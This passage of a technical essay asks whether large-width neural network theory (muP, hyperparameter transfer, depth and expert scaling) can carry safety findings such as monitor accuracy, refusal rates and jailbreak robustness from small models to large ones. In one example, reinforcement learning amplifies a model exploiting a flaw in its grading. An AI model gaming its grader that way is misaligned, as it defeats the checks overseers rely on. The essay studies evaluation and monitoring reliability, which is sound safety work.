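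On this task, the error of an infinitely wide network falls as P⁻², while the variance from finite width is about 1/n. The two become comparable, and finite width starts to matter, when P is about √n, ignoring constants. If the infinite-width error instead falls as P^(−β), this happens when P is about n^(1/β). At width 10,000, that is 100 examples for β = 2 and 100 million for β = 0.5.

Vyas and colleagues found that harder tasks, on which the error falls slowly, needed wider networks. The formula might seem to imply that finite width matters less for these tasks, but it covers only variance, and most of the deviation on them was bias. It would be a mistake to use n^(1/β) to calculate a safe amount of data for a language model.

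### Faster convergence with stronger feature learning

Supporters of the feature-learning limit can reply, with good evidence, that many of these failures are specific to the lazy limit. In the polynomial experiments, stronger feature learning delayed finite-width effects. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues varied the strength of feature learning directly and found that stronger feature learning brought the loss curves of networks with different widths closer together, both in plain networks and in convolutional networks trained on images.

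Bordelon and Pehlevan's calculations support the same conclusion. The kernels they calculated for infinite width almost perfectly matched those of a small network trained on ten images, at widths of about 500 and above. In a separate experiment, convolutional networks with 250 and 500 channels learned to tell two kinds of image apart at nearly the same rate. The agreement was less close for the feature kernels of deeper layers, which matters for a monitor that reads those layers.

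Very strong feature learning slows training, so the compute budget limits how far developers can increase it to make extrapolation easier. Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues found that the loss first stays flat for a period proportional to the strength of feature learning. During this period the final-layer kernel is already aligning with the task, so the readings from a monitor on internal activations could shift while the loss barely changes.

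Their experiments included no language models. Faster convergence also doesn't explain the late-training exponents, because Vyas and colleagues found those exponents in networks that already used muP. The feature-learning limit is a much better starting point than the lazy one, but the size of the remaining correction still has to be measured.

### Which forecasts the evidence supports

The evidence for the first condition, a known trend, is strongest for the loss, predictions on individual inputs, feature kernels and attention matrices. Under muP, all of these settle as width grows if depth, data and training time are held fixed. The width required depends on both the observable and the task. *Extending μP* (2026) reports that the best learning rate for small GPT-style models stopped changing at a width of 128 or 256, depending on the training algorithm. This is far below the width of roughly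 4,000 that Vyas and colleagues' language models needed, so a stable learning rate doesn't show that a model's predictions have settled.

The second condition, an error estimate at the target size, is harder to meet. Early in training, or on easy tasks, wide networks differ so little that a team could use one as a direct substitute for a wider one. Later in training, the team would need to fit the exponent and test the fit on a larger model, much as Wu and Wei did for probes. The theory gives a reason to expect a limit and specifies how to scale the learning rates, but it doesn't yet provide a reliable error estimate for a long training run.

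None of these studies measured harmful-answer rates, refusal rates or the accuracy of a safety monitor, and none followed models through post-training. Vyas and colleagues suggest that their results may extend to linear probes and fine-tuning, but they did not test this. The monitor experiment proposed earlier, with widths from 500 to 4,000, would be a natural way to find out. It should include measurements at several points in training, because a forecast that is accurate a tenth of the way through could fail by the end.

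## What does carrying training settings from small to large models show?

Developers already use large-width theory to extrapolate when they choose a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one, the main use of hyperparameter transfer. In 2022 Yang, Hu and colleagues showed that under muP, settings tuned on small models stay close to the best ones for much larger models, up to the scale of GPT-3. Their method tunes the small model on the same data as the large one, and *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) repeats their warning that the settings may not hold for other datasets. Many open language models have since used variants of muP.

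*Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) reports that under the standard parametrization, the best learning rate fell by a factor of three as the models widened, and reusing the small model's rate raised the loss by 1.1% to 8.7%. Under muP, the small model's rate carried over without retuning.

A success like this shows that the best learning rate barely moves with width. It says much less about how well the larger model will perform, let alone how it will behave. Take an invented case in which x is the logarithm of the learning rate and

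loss = (x − 2)² + 10/√n

The best value of the training setting x is 2 at every width n, so x transfers perfectly. But the lowest loss falls from 1 at width 100 to 0.1 at width 10,000, and you couldn't learn this from how well x transfers.

### Three gaps

Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, make this distinction precise. They compare a network of width n with its infinite-width limit using three quantities:

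- the loss gap aₙ, the difference between the lowest loss at width n and the lowest loss at infinite width, each with its own best settings
- the settings gap bₙ, the distance between those two best settings
- the transfer gap cₙ, the extra loss at infinite width from using the settings that were best at width n

The transfer gap depends on the square of the settings gap because the loss curve is roughly a parabola near its minimum. If H is the curvature there, missing the best setting by bₙ raises the loss by about ½H·bₙ². With all constants set to 1, and with the loss gap aₙ and the settings gap bₙ both equal to 1/n, a network of width 1,000 has a loss gap of 0.001 and a transfer gap of 0.000001. The small model's loss is then a thousand times further from the limit than the loss a large model would reach with the small model's settings.

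Convergence of the loss alone limits the settings gap. If the curves for width n and infinite width never differ by more than ε, the setting that is best at width n gives an infinite-width loss at most 2ε above the minimum. A parabola rises by 2ε within a distance proportional to √ε from its minimum, so bₙ is at most of order √aₙ, and cₙ at most of order aₙ. Ghosh and colleagues call transfer fast if bₙ shrinks faster than √aₙ. If bₙ were 1/√n in the example, the transfer gap at width 1,000 would be 0.001, as large as the loss gap.

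They prove that fast transfer is also the condition for saving compute. A developer who tunes one setting directly on the large model must divide the compute budget between a wider model and a finer search. When a training run takes n² compute and aₙ = bₙ = 1/n, a hundredfold larger budget cuts the excess loss by a factor of about 6.3 with direct tuning and 10 with transfer. With bₙ = 1/√n, the factor is about 6.3 for both methods, and tuning on a small model has no advantage as the budget grows.

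### When the best setting moves

Even when a limit exists, small models may give no sign of where it is. Ghosh and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks under muP on a function that depended on 15 of their 64 inputs. As width grew to 4,096, the best learning rate appeared to converge steadily to about 0.1. At width 8,192 it jumped abruptly, and the earlier value was clearly worse for wider networks.

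The loss curve in this experiment had two valleys. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that each layer has its own best learning rate, and that the overall best value jumps when a different layer starts to contribute more to reducing the loss. When they divided the second layer's rate by 50, the curves had roughly one valley, transfer became more stable and the loss fell. So the jump was avoidable, but the remedy required knowing that there were two ways of reducing the loss. The best value of a safety setting could jump in the same way if a larger model produced a behaviour by a different mechanism.

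Transfer can also be slow without any jump. In another experiment, a two-layer network learned to tell whether a point in 64 dimensions lay inside a ball, a task that needs a very wide network. The best learning rate kept drifting, and the fitted bₙ shrank only about as fast as √aₙ. By contrast, Ghosh and colleagues proved fast transfer for the regularization strength of a model with fixed random features, where aₙ and bₙ both shrink as 1/n. That result does not generalise to practice, however, since *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) warns that muP generally can't transfer regularization settings.

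### Proofs for linear networks

*A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (Hayou, 2026) gave the first proof that the best learning rate has a nonzero limit in a deep network. The proof covers a linear network trained by gradient descent on all the examples at once, with the first and last layers fixed at their random starting weights.

Suppose a network is trained on one example, with target y and inputs whose squares average 1. At infinite width the output starts at zero, and in the first step each of the L trained layers adds ηy to it, where η is the learning rate. The output becomes ηLy, which equals the target when η = 1/L, so the best rate for ten layers is 0.1. At finite width the output also contains terms in η² and higher powers, but these shrink as the width n grows, and the best rate differs from its infinite-width value by at most order 1/√n.

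Hayou proves convergence for later steps but not its speed, so the theorem doesn't establish fast transfer beyond the first step. The proof for later steps also assumes that the limiting loss has a single best learning rate. After one step, the best rate goes to zero as width grows under the standard parametrization, and grows without bound under neural tangent scaling.

*Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (Sakai and Imaizumi, 2026) obtains speeds by simplifying the network further, to a single trained layer. For a fixed number of steps, aₙ and bₙ usually shrink as 1/√n and cₙ as 1/n, so transfer is fast. If the number of steps T grows with width, the ratio of cₙ to aₙ is proportional to T/√n. With the constants set to 1, that ratio at width 10,000 is 0.1 for 10 steps and 1 for 100 steps. The proof requires T to grow more slowly than √n, but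 language models train for many thousands of steps.

They also found an exception when the network learns every pattern in the data at the same rate. The best learning rate still converges as 1/√n, but the transfer gap stays a fixed fraction of the loss gap. Both gaps are then tiny, so the failure would do little harm, but it shows that a converging learning rate does not guarantee fast transfer. Their analysis also includes a real case like the invented formula above, in which some effects of finite width change the lowest loss without moving the best learning rate to leading order.

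### A stable part and a sensitive part of training

To explain why the best learning rate settles faster than the loss, Ghosh and colleagues propose that only part of training determines it. They first smooth the weights over time, since large learning rates make them oscillate. A small change to a weight matrix alters the loss by approximately the sum of each entry's gradient times its change. They split this sum into contributions from perpendicular directions and rank these by size. Added up over all steps and layers, the k largest contributions form the top part and the rest form the residual.

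They tested the idea on four-layer Llama-style models with widths from 128 to 2,048, trained on Wikipedia text with Adam. The top 60 directions accounted for most of the fall in loss, and their contribution was nearly the same at every width. Wider models improved mainly in the residual, the rest of the fall in loss, especially late in training. Near the best learning rate, the residual depended little on the rate, so it barely shifted the optimum. The loss above its estimated limit fell with width n as n^(−0.52), a factor of about 4.2 over this range, yet the learning rate tuned at width 128 was still almost the best at width 2,048.

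GPT-2-style models trained on a billion tokens of web text gave a similar but less clean result. The evidence is qualitative in both cases, and the widest network is again used to approximate an infinitely wide one. The evidence still fits Vyas and colleagues' finding that narrow networks fall behind wide ones later in training.

Learning rates transferred less well with Muon, a training algorithm that makes an update about equally strong in all directions of a weight matrix. In the Llama-style models, only about the first 10 directions contributed the same amount at different widths. The best learning rate shifted more than with Adam, and the rate tuned at width 128 was noticeably worse than the best rate for the widest models. Ghosh and colleagues then tried Dion, a related algorithm that can limit how many directions get equally strong updates. The learning rate transferred almost perfectly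 with a cap of 128 directions, but as imperfectly as with Muon when the number of directions grew with width. This supports the explanation, but not completely, because the capped version's decomposition still partly resembled Muon's. A team that changes the training algorithm between its small and large models should therefore treat this as a change in the scaling path.

### Easy and hard examples

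Ghosh and colleagues next asked which examples each part of training helps the network learn. They trained two-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and gave each image an index equal to the average rank of the directions that changed its loss. At width 128 the mean index was about 13, so the network learned most images through the top directions. The images with the lowest indices were simple pictures of aeroplanes.

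For the easiest quarter of the images, the best learning rate was nearly the same at every width and close to the best rate for the whole set. For the hardest 5%, the best rate fell markedly as width grew and transferred less well across widths. The set of hardest images also varied more between networks with different widths or random seeds than the set of easiest images did.

An average can hide this. Let x again be the logarithm of the learning rate, this time to base 2 and measured from the best value for easy examples. If easy examples have loss x² and make up 95% of the data, while hard ones have loss (x + 1)², the average is

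0.95 · x² + 0.05 · (x + 1)²

which is lowest at x = −0.05. The overall best rate has moved by about 3%, although the hard examples would do best at half the original rate. Someone watching only the average would conclude that the setting transfers well.

Ghosh and colleagues warn that transferred settings may work poorly for a measure concentrated on hard examples. Safety findings about unusual inputs may likewise depend on the part of training that changes with width, though this is a further inference that their experiments do not test. Jailbreaks and rare kinds of harmful request contribute little to the average loss, so a learning rate that transfers well for that loss is weak evidence about them. The inference could fail because an unusual prompt isn't necessarily a hard one. For example, a model may recognise a strange request for a weapon through very common features. Findings that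 depend on width could also still follow a regular trend, since the residual improved consistently with width. Testing the inference would require calculating the index for safety prompts in language models and checking whether prompts with high values give less consistent results across widths.

### Other explanations for transfer

Several studies of language models suggest that factors other than a match between real training and muP's infinite-width limit account for much of the success in transferring training settings. Successful transfer is therefore not necessarily evidence that real training matches that limit.

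*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn et al., 2025) measures how much a layer's output changes at each step, relative to the output's size. This equals the relative change in the weights times an alignment ratio, which measures how much better the update lines up with the layer's inputs than the existing weights do. The derivation of muP assumes this ratio grows as the square root of width. Under that assumption, a model 16 times wider should change its weights a quarter as fast, in relative terms, to keep its features changing at the same rate.

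In Llama-style models, this assumption held only briefly. The ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width, partly because each batch contained about a million tokens, far more than the width of any layer. From then on, all widths needed the same relative change in the weights, which weight decay supplied. Late in training, this change is proportional to √(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of weight decay. For a model 16 times wider, muP divides η by 16. If λ stays the same, the weights change a quarter as fast, which is too slow. If λ is multiplied by 16, ηλ stays constant and the features move at the same rate in both models. The learning rate transferred well only when λ was increased this way.

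On this account, the remaining benefit of muP is a gentler start to training. Kosson and colleagues largely reproduced this benefit without muP by raising the learning rate gradually along an exponential curve, though this needed some tuning and was less stable at high rates. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) likewise summarises research showing that muP helps mainly early in training and that longer runs need adjustments to weight decay.

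Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point to a different cause. They identified four differences between muP and a standard parametrization whose learning rates all shrink as 1/width, and trained GPT-style models with all 16 combinations. The decisive difference was the learning rate of the embedding layer, the input layer that looks up a list of numbers for each token. This rate does not need to shrink with width. Keeping it from shrinking made the standard parametrization about as good as muP, and shrinking it in muP brought back unstable training. The models had up to about a billion parameters, and each setting was run with one random seed.

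Kalra and Barkeshli found reliable transfer in some cases without any weight decay, which seems to contradict Kosson and colleagues. The results may still be compatible. Kosson and colleagues never shrank the embedding layer's learning rate, and Kalra and Barkeshli kept ηλ constant across widths in their main experiments with weight decay. In those experiments, each team therefore avoided the problem the other identified.

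Kalra and Barkeshli also extend the fast-transfer test. If the loss gap shrinks as n^(−α), the settings gap as n^(−β), and the curvature changes as n^γ, they require

α − 2β + γ < 0

If the curvature is constant, this condition is the same as Ghosh and colleagues'. If the curve gets sharper as width increases, the same error in the learning rate does more harm. When they gave each model 20 training tokens per parameter, as developers often do, most versions met the condition without weight decay. With stronger weight decay, the left side of the condition rose to about zero.

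In *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers*, Shigida, Hanin and Gromov (2026) studied transformers that keep their weights and activations at fixed lengths. They found that the learning rate did not transfer across width or training length in the published design. Updates and activations were only partly aligned, so they chose a scaling rule between those for full and no alignment. For a model 16 times wider, their rule divides the learning rate of the hidden layers by 8, while muP divides it by 16. Transfer across width was then nearly perfect and somewhat better than with muP. They also had to lower the rate for longer training, halving it for every eightfold increase in tokens.

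In *Measuring the local shape of learning-rate transfer curves*, Ishikawa, Yokota and Karakida (2026) relate transfer to the edge of stability. In their experiments, learning rates transferred when sharpness settled near 2/η at every width. They also show that some combinations of normalization and weight decay flatten the curve of loss against learning rate, so that almost any learning rate works at any size. In that case, successful transfer is no evidence of whether the networks resemble each other.

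*GQA-μP* (2026) describes the reverse case, in which an implementation passed the usual check that signals keep a stable size as width grows, but its learning rate did not transfer. So neither stable signals nor a transferable learning rate implies the other.

### The same test for a safety measure

None of these studies measured a safety quantity, but a team could apply the test to a safety setting, such as the number of refusal examples used in fine-tuning. The harmful-answer rate alone would be a poor measure, because adding examples might keep lowering it while making the model refuse harmless requests. The team would need a score that is best at an intermediate number of examples, such as the harmful-answer rate plus the rate of refusing harmless requests.

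If we replace the loss with that score, aₙ is the difference between the best score at width n and its limit, and bₙ is the distance between the best setting at width n and its limit. Carrying the setting over is fast if bₙ shrinks faster than √aₙ. In the invented results below, the limiting score is 0.10, bₙ is measured in doublings of the number of examples, and missing the best setting by one doubling worsens the score by 0.1.

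| Width | Best score | aₙ | bₙ | cₙ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 4,000 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.00006 |

Each fourfold increase in width halves aₙ and quarters bₙ, so the setting passes the test. Reusing the best setting from width 1,000 on a very wide model would worsen its score by 0.001. Using the score from width 1,000 to predict the very wide model's score would give an error of 0.04, 40 times as large.

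To produce such a table, the team would have to try a range of settings at every width, using several random seeds and keeping the rest of the scaling path fixed. It would then fit the limits and both rates of convergence, and compare the transferred setting with a freshly tuned one on a wider model left out of the fit. The sweeps would need many trials because scores differ little near the optimum. For example, distinguishing a harmful-answer rate of 2.0% from one of 2.5% takes about 7,000 trials at each setting. The team should also repeat the analysis on unusual prompts alone. Some settings, such as which layer to probe, would probably fail to transfer, since Manek found that the best layer differed between model sizes.

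Passing would justify reusing the setting, but to know what happens to its 2% rate, the team needs aₙ for that rate. It therefore has to measure the rate at several widths and show that it approaches a limit.

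## Do larger models differ from smaller ones only in width?

Developers rarely scale up a model by width alone. If the 100-billion-parameter model were only a wider version of the small one, measurements at several widths would be enough. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count about 12n²L parameters in a transformer of width n with L layers, leaving out the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back. If width is 64 times depth, as on the path described earlier, a model with 1 billion parameters has about 27 layers of width 1,750, and one with 100 billion has about 127 layers of width 8,100, so width grows only 4.6-fold. At 20 tokens per parameter, a common ratio, the training data grows from 20 billion tokens to 2 trillion. The larger model may also have sparse layers, a different training algorithm and far more post-training.

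### Depth

Each block of a transformer computes an adjustment and adds it to a running signal h. To keep very deep networks stable, theorists multiply the adjustment by a power of the depth:

h_(ℓ+1) = h_ℓ + L^(−α) · F_ℓ(h_ℓ)

Here F_ℓ is block number ℓ, and α lies between ½ and 1. Before training, the L adjustments are random and partly cancel, so their sum has size about √L · L^(−α). If α were below ½, the sum would grow with depth.

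The multiplier removes much of the trouble that depth causes in plain networks. In the deep linear network worked through earlier, the logarithm of the squared signal had a variance of about 2L/n across random starts. In a linear residual network with α = ½, each layer contributes a variance of about 4/(nL), so the total is about 4/n at any depth. At width 1,000, going from 10 layers to 1,000 raises the plain network's variance from 0.02 to 2, while the residual network's stays at or below about 0.004. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) reports that in such a network, unlike a plain one, the order of the width and depth limits does not matter, even during training.

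Theorists disagree about which α to use. Suppose a block multiplies its input by two weights, w₁ and w₂. If L blocks together change the output by a fixed amount, each contributes about 1/L, so each weight moves by about L^(α−1). The interaction between the two weight changes is then about L^(α−1) times as large as the effect of changing one weight alone. This ratio is the same at every depth if α = 1, but if α = ½ it is 1/√L, which falls eightfold from 2 to 128 blocks. Each block then moves closer to the lazy regime as depth increases, which makes a shallow network a poor guide to a deep one.

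Dey and colleagues named the α = 1 version CompleteP. They trained transformers with between 2 and 128 layers on 300 million tokens each, and the best learning rate and initial weight scale stayed stable across depths only with CompleteP. When they trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the learning rate mattered less, but CompleteP still reached the lowest loss. In models of about 1.5 billion parameters, it needed 12% less compute than muP at the best shape and 34% less at 179 layers.

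In *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025) found instead that learning rates transferred across depth at both α = ½ and α = 1. Their largest model did slightly better at ½. Their transformers had extra normalization, but removing it did not reproduce the failure that Dey and colleagues saw. They also noticed that Dey and colleagues' public code set one constant in the training algorithm differently from what the paper recommended. Dey and colleagues have since corrected the code, but nobody has shown that the error explains the disagreement.

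In *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace part of the dispute to how many layers of weights each block has. If each block has only one, the second-order effect doesn't exist and 1/√L is allowed. With two or more, as in transformers, their conditions require 1/L. In their GPT-2-style models, settings often failed to transfer under the 1/√L rule. Shigida and colleagues conclude that transfer at α = 1 appears uncontested and that other values are unsettled. A team that can choose its scaling path should therefore prefer α = 1, although some theorists argue that α = ½ lets different layers learn more varied features.

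A joint limit also suggests how to match layers between models. If a very deep network changes smoothly from block to block, layers correspond by fractional position, so layer 9 of 27 matches roughly layer 42 of 127. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used this rule to transfer depth-dependent training settings to deeper models. The rule may fail for safety monitors, since the best layer for Manek's probes was late in some small Qwen models and early in larger ones. However, those Qwen models may not have followed a scaling path with a joint limit.

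### What width and depth each contribute

*Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression* (Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan, 2025) solves a case in which width and depth have different roles. A simplified transformer reads P input-output examples in its prompt and predicts the output for a new input. It learns from the prompt without changing its weights, and each layer in effect performs one step of gradient descent on the examples.

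When the input statistics differ from prompt to prompt, the loss is approximately

loss = c₁·t^(−β/(2+β)) + c₂·n^(−νβ) + c₃·L^(−β) + c₄·P^(−νβ)

where t is training time and the constants β and ν describe the difficulty of the task. Take β = 1 and ν = 2, set c₂ and c₃ to 1, and assume ample training and long prompts. A model with width 10 and depth 10 then has a loss of 0.11. Making it ten times wider lowers the loss only to 0.1001, and making it ten times deeper lowers it to 0.02. A team that varied only the width would correctly find a limit of 0.1 for 10 layers, but a very wide model with 100 layers would have a loss of 0.01.

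At a fixed compute budget, the best depth in this solvable model grows with width n as n^ν. For inputs with finite total variance, ν is above 1, so depth should grow faster than width. Dey and colleagues found the opposite in language models, where the best ratio of width to depth rose with model size. They fitted only three sizes, but the mismatch is a reason to use the solvable model for its separate width and depth terms, not its exponents.

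The result for fixed input statistics is more worrying for safety tests. With long prompts, one layer can then reach zero loss, and extra layers bring no benefit. But the model has memorized the statistics of its training inputs. If the variance of the inputs along one direction changes by a factor s, the error along that direction, relative to always guessing zero, becomes

(1 − s)^(2L)

For s = 1.5, the error is 25% of the error from guessing zero with one layer and 0.4% with four. For s = 3, it is 4 times the error from guessing zero with one layer and 256 times with four. The two models are indistinguishable on inputs like those they trained on, but whether the deeper one does better on other inputs depends on how far those inputs have shifted.

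### More data and longer training

Width corrections describe how far a finite network is from its infinite-width limit, but changing the training data moves that limit. Suppose a monitor's error is 0.05 + 10/n at width n in models trained on 20 billion tokens. Measurements at widths of 500, 1,000 and 2,000 would give 0.07, 0.06 and 0.055, and the team would correctly infer a limit of 0.05. If training on 2 trillion tokens lowers the limit to 0.02, the team's forecast for a large model trained on that data will be more than double the actual error. The extra data could also teach the model something that raises the monitor's error. To find out which happens, the team has to vary the amount of data as well as the width.

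Longer training adds to this, because deviations from the limit can grow during training. On the path from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters, width grows 4.6-fold, while training steps grow 100-fold at a fixed batch size. The larger model could therefore be further from its own limit than the smaller one, unless a lower learning rate or larger batches compensate.

Training settings need adjusting too. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that the best learning rate fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of steps, so it would fall tenfold with 100 times as many steps. It would fall 4.6-fold under the cube-root rule that Shigida and colleagues measured on a different kind of transformer. When Mlodozeniec and colleagues increased the data by using larger batches and kept the number of steps fixed, the learning rate transferred almost perfectly. They expect this to fail once batches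 become too large.

They also give a real example of settings that transfer while their benefit changes. At 50 million parameters, they tuned separate settings for 13 types of component, and a model with one shared set of settings needed 2.3 times as much training to do as well. They then carried both sets over to a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with about 420 times the compute. The separate settings were still better, but the speed-up fell from 2.3 times to about 1.3 times. They don't know whether the transfer was imperfect or the advantage is smaller in large models.

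### Sparse experts and other optimizers

Many recent large models use mixture-of-experts layers. These contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. Such a model can grow by adding experts, widening each one or using more of them per token, and these ways of growing do not necessarily lead to the same limit.

In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Experts Layers*, Jiang, Bordelon and colleagues (2026) derived a joint limit of width, depth, expert size and number of experts that holds if the fraction of experts active for each token stays fixed. Settings for the learning rate and starting weights then transferred between models with 51 million and about 2 billion parameters, all trained on a billion tokens. They don't expect transfer when the active fraction changes, because an expert trains only on the tokens it receives. With a batch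 of a million tokens, each expert receives about 250,000 if a quarter of the experts are active and about 31,000 if one in 32 is. In *μ-Parametrization for Mixture of Experts* (2025), the best learning rate transferred across changes in the number of experts but not across changes in granularity, which is how finely the layer divides its capacity among experts.

In *How to Scale Mixture-of-Experts*, Vankadara, Haas and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of growing these models and found that muP can fail even when it meets all its usual conditions.

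| What grows | Result under muP | Proposed repair |
|---|---|---|
| Network width and expert width | larger models do better; learning rate transfers | start the router's weights at zero |
| Network width and number of experts | neither is reliable | start the experts' outputs with more variance |
| All three | neither is reliable | give all experts the same starting weights |

Part of the reason is that the outputs of K experts with independent random weights largely cancel, so their average shrinks as 1/√K. Some of the signals passing through the layer therefore weaken as the number of experts grows, which makes the rest of training depend on size. The repairs prevent this but lead to a different limit from muP's, so two developers who add experts in the same way could be approaching different infinite-size limits.

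It is easier to derive scaling rules for an optimizer than to describe the limit that models trained with it approach. Zheng and colleagues derived width and depth rules for nine optimizers, including AdamW, Muon and Shampoo, and *Learning Rate Transfer and Feature Learning Across Depth for Constrained Spectral Optimizers* (2026) extends CompleteP's conditions to another family of optimizers. Zheng and colleagues start from one training step in a linear network and need further assumptions to cover several steps and non-linear units. Vankadara and colleagues fully describe the limit for plain gradient descent, which supports their rules for it, but they derive their rules for Adam heuristically. These results don't imply that a model trained with AdamW and one trained with Muon approach the same limit, so a team that switches between them has no theoretical reason to expect a safety finding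 to carry over.

### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

All these limits describe training on supplied data, and the experiments supporting them measure pretraining or similar tasks. But most safety findings concern models after post-training.

The kernel view is most promising for short fine-tuning runs, in which language models seem to change almost linearly. In such runs, the ratio H(x, a)/H(a, a) from the lazy limit, calculated with the pretrained model's neural tangent kernel, estimates how much training on an example a spills over to a question x. A team can calculate this ratio before fine-tuning because it requires gradients but no training run. If the ratio between insecure code and questions about harm averaged 0.01 in the small model and 0.03 in the large one, the theory would predict about three times as much spillover in the large one. Calculating the large model's ratio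 requires access to that pretrained model, so this method would replace a fine-tuning experiment on the large model but not an extrapolation from the small one.

Many teams fine-tune with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights W fixed and add a product BA. The matrix A reduces n signals to a small number r, and B expands them back to n. Under muP's rule for Adam, the learning rate for A should shrink as 1/n because A has n inputs, while the rate for B can stay constant because B has only r. If both matrices used the 1/n rate, B would learn more slowly in wider models. The learning rate alone could then explain a team's finding that harmful fine-tuning has less effect on larger models.

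Reinforcement learning is harder to treat this way because the model generates its own training data. Suppose a model shows some rewarded behaviour, such as exploiting a flaw in the grading, with probability p. In the simplest version of the method, training raises the log-odds of the behaviour at a rate of p(1 − p). A model that starts at p = 10% reaches 80% after 20 units of training time, while one that starts at 1% reaches only 1.2%. The second model needs 108 units to reach 50%, compared with 13 for the first. Practical algorithms change these numbers, but a modest difference between two pretrained models can still become very large. Fitting a curve of the behaviour's frequency against reinforcement-learning compute would help only if the team also knew how the starting probability changes with model size.

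*aiXamine*, the largest comparison of post-training methods and model sizes here, ran 46 tests of safety, security and privacy on 121 models. In the Qwen3.5 family, the overall score rose from 59.0 at 0.8 billion parameters to 73.4 at 4 billion, then by only about 3 more points up to 27 billion. Changing the training of a single base model could affect scores much more. Distillation from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cut one model's score for resisting adversarially altered text from 56.9 to 2.6. Another distillation method, used for the Cogito models, raised a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the same measure.

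The score of 2.6 should be treated with some caution, because random guessing should get a third to a half of the answers right on classification tasks like these, such as deciding whether a review is positive. A model that scores far lower may be giving answers in a form the scoring doesn't accept, as well as being fooled. But the models' activations also point to a large change. On 50 adversarial prompts, the final-layer activations of the R1-distilled models had an average cosine similarity of less than 0.1 to those of their base models, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For the Cogito models, the average was 0.83 on the Llama base and 0.53 on the Qwen base. A monitor trained on a base model's activations may therefore fail on a distilled version with the same width and depth.

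### Rules for reusing safety evidence

Developers already have to decide when evidence about one model applies to another. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow to comply with the AI Act, reduces some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison is based on benchmark results and on similarities such as architecture, and developers can skip independent external evaluation for a model that qualifies. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* adds that developers don't have to publish safety summaries for such models.

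The usual example applies safety evidence from a large model to smaller ones. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a hypothetical developer training Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar mitigations to the others, it has little more to do for them. The hypothetical team wants to reason from small to large, and a 100-billion-parameter model would probably fail the benchmark comparison with a 1-billion-parameter one. Reasoning from large to small can fail too, since developers often distil their smaller models and *aiXamine* suggests that distillation can weaken robustness. The benchmark comparison would detect this only if it included tests of robustness.

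The code also deals with growth in compute. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, developers run lighter evaluations at trigger points, which they can define by training compute, time or stage of development, and must describe and justify in their safety frameworks. They also carry out a full assessment before release, but needn't repeat parts of earlier assessments that are still appropriate.

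These rules rely on benchmarks, resemblance and the developer's own justification, not on large-width theory. Compute triggers still avoid many of the problems described above. A developer who tests the 100-billion-parameter model each time its training compute grows fourfold is comparing it with an earlier version of itself. The width, depth and architecture stay the same, and each extrapolation is short. These tests can't show what post-training will change, so the developer has to test again after post-training.

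## Do average-case predictions bound rare and adversarial failures?

Testing the finished model removes the need to extrapolate across size, but it can still miss rare failures. If a model fails once in a million uses, a team that runs 1,000 trials has a 99.9% chance of seeing no failures. The team could then conclude with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the true rate. A theory that predicted the rate of such failures would be very valuable, but the large-width theories mostly predict averages.

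### Averages over networks and over inputs

Roberts and Yaida, like Bordelon and Pehlevan, fix a set of inputs and describe how the outputs vary across random initializations. A safety team, however, has one fixed network and wants to know how often it fails across many inputs. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, borrow terms from statistical physics, calling an average over weights "annealed" and an average over inputs for one set of weights "quenched".

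The annealed average can hide large differences in failure rate between networks. Suppose every network trained by one recipe fails on one input in a million. Under a second recipe, 999 networks in 1,000 never fail, and the other one fails on one input in 1,000. The average failure rate is one in a million for both recipes, but a developer using the second has a 0.1% chance of releasing a network that fails 1,000 times as often as the average.

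Wider networks are more alike, which should reduce this problem. However, theorists have derived that result for kernels and typical outputs, and a small difference in those can make a large difference to a rare event.

### A correction of 0.1% or 400%

Take a symmetric random variable x with mean 0 and variance 1. Its excess kurtosis k is the average of x⁴ minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. If k is small, the first correction multiplies the Gaussian density by

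1 + (k/24) · (x⁴ − 6x² + 3)

The table shows the resulting change for k = 0.01 and k = 0.06, the value across random starts for the earlier linear network with 10 layers of 1,000 units.

| Distance from the mean | Change in density, k = 0.01 | Change in density, k = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | −0.08% | −0.5% |
| 3 | +1.3% | +7.5% |
| 5 | +20% | +120% |
| 10 | +392% | +2,350% |

At ten standard deviations the expansion is no longer trustworthy. With k = −0.01, it would even give a negative density, which is impossible.

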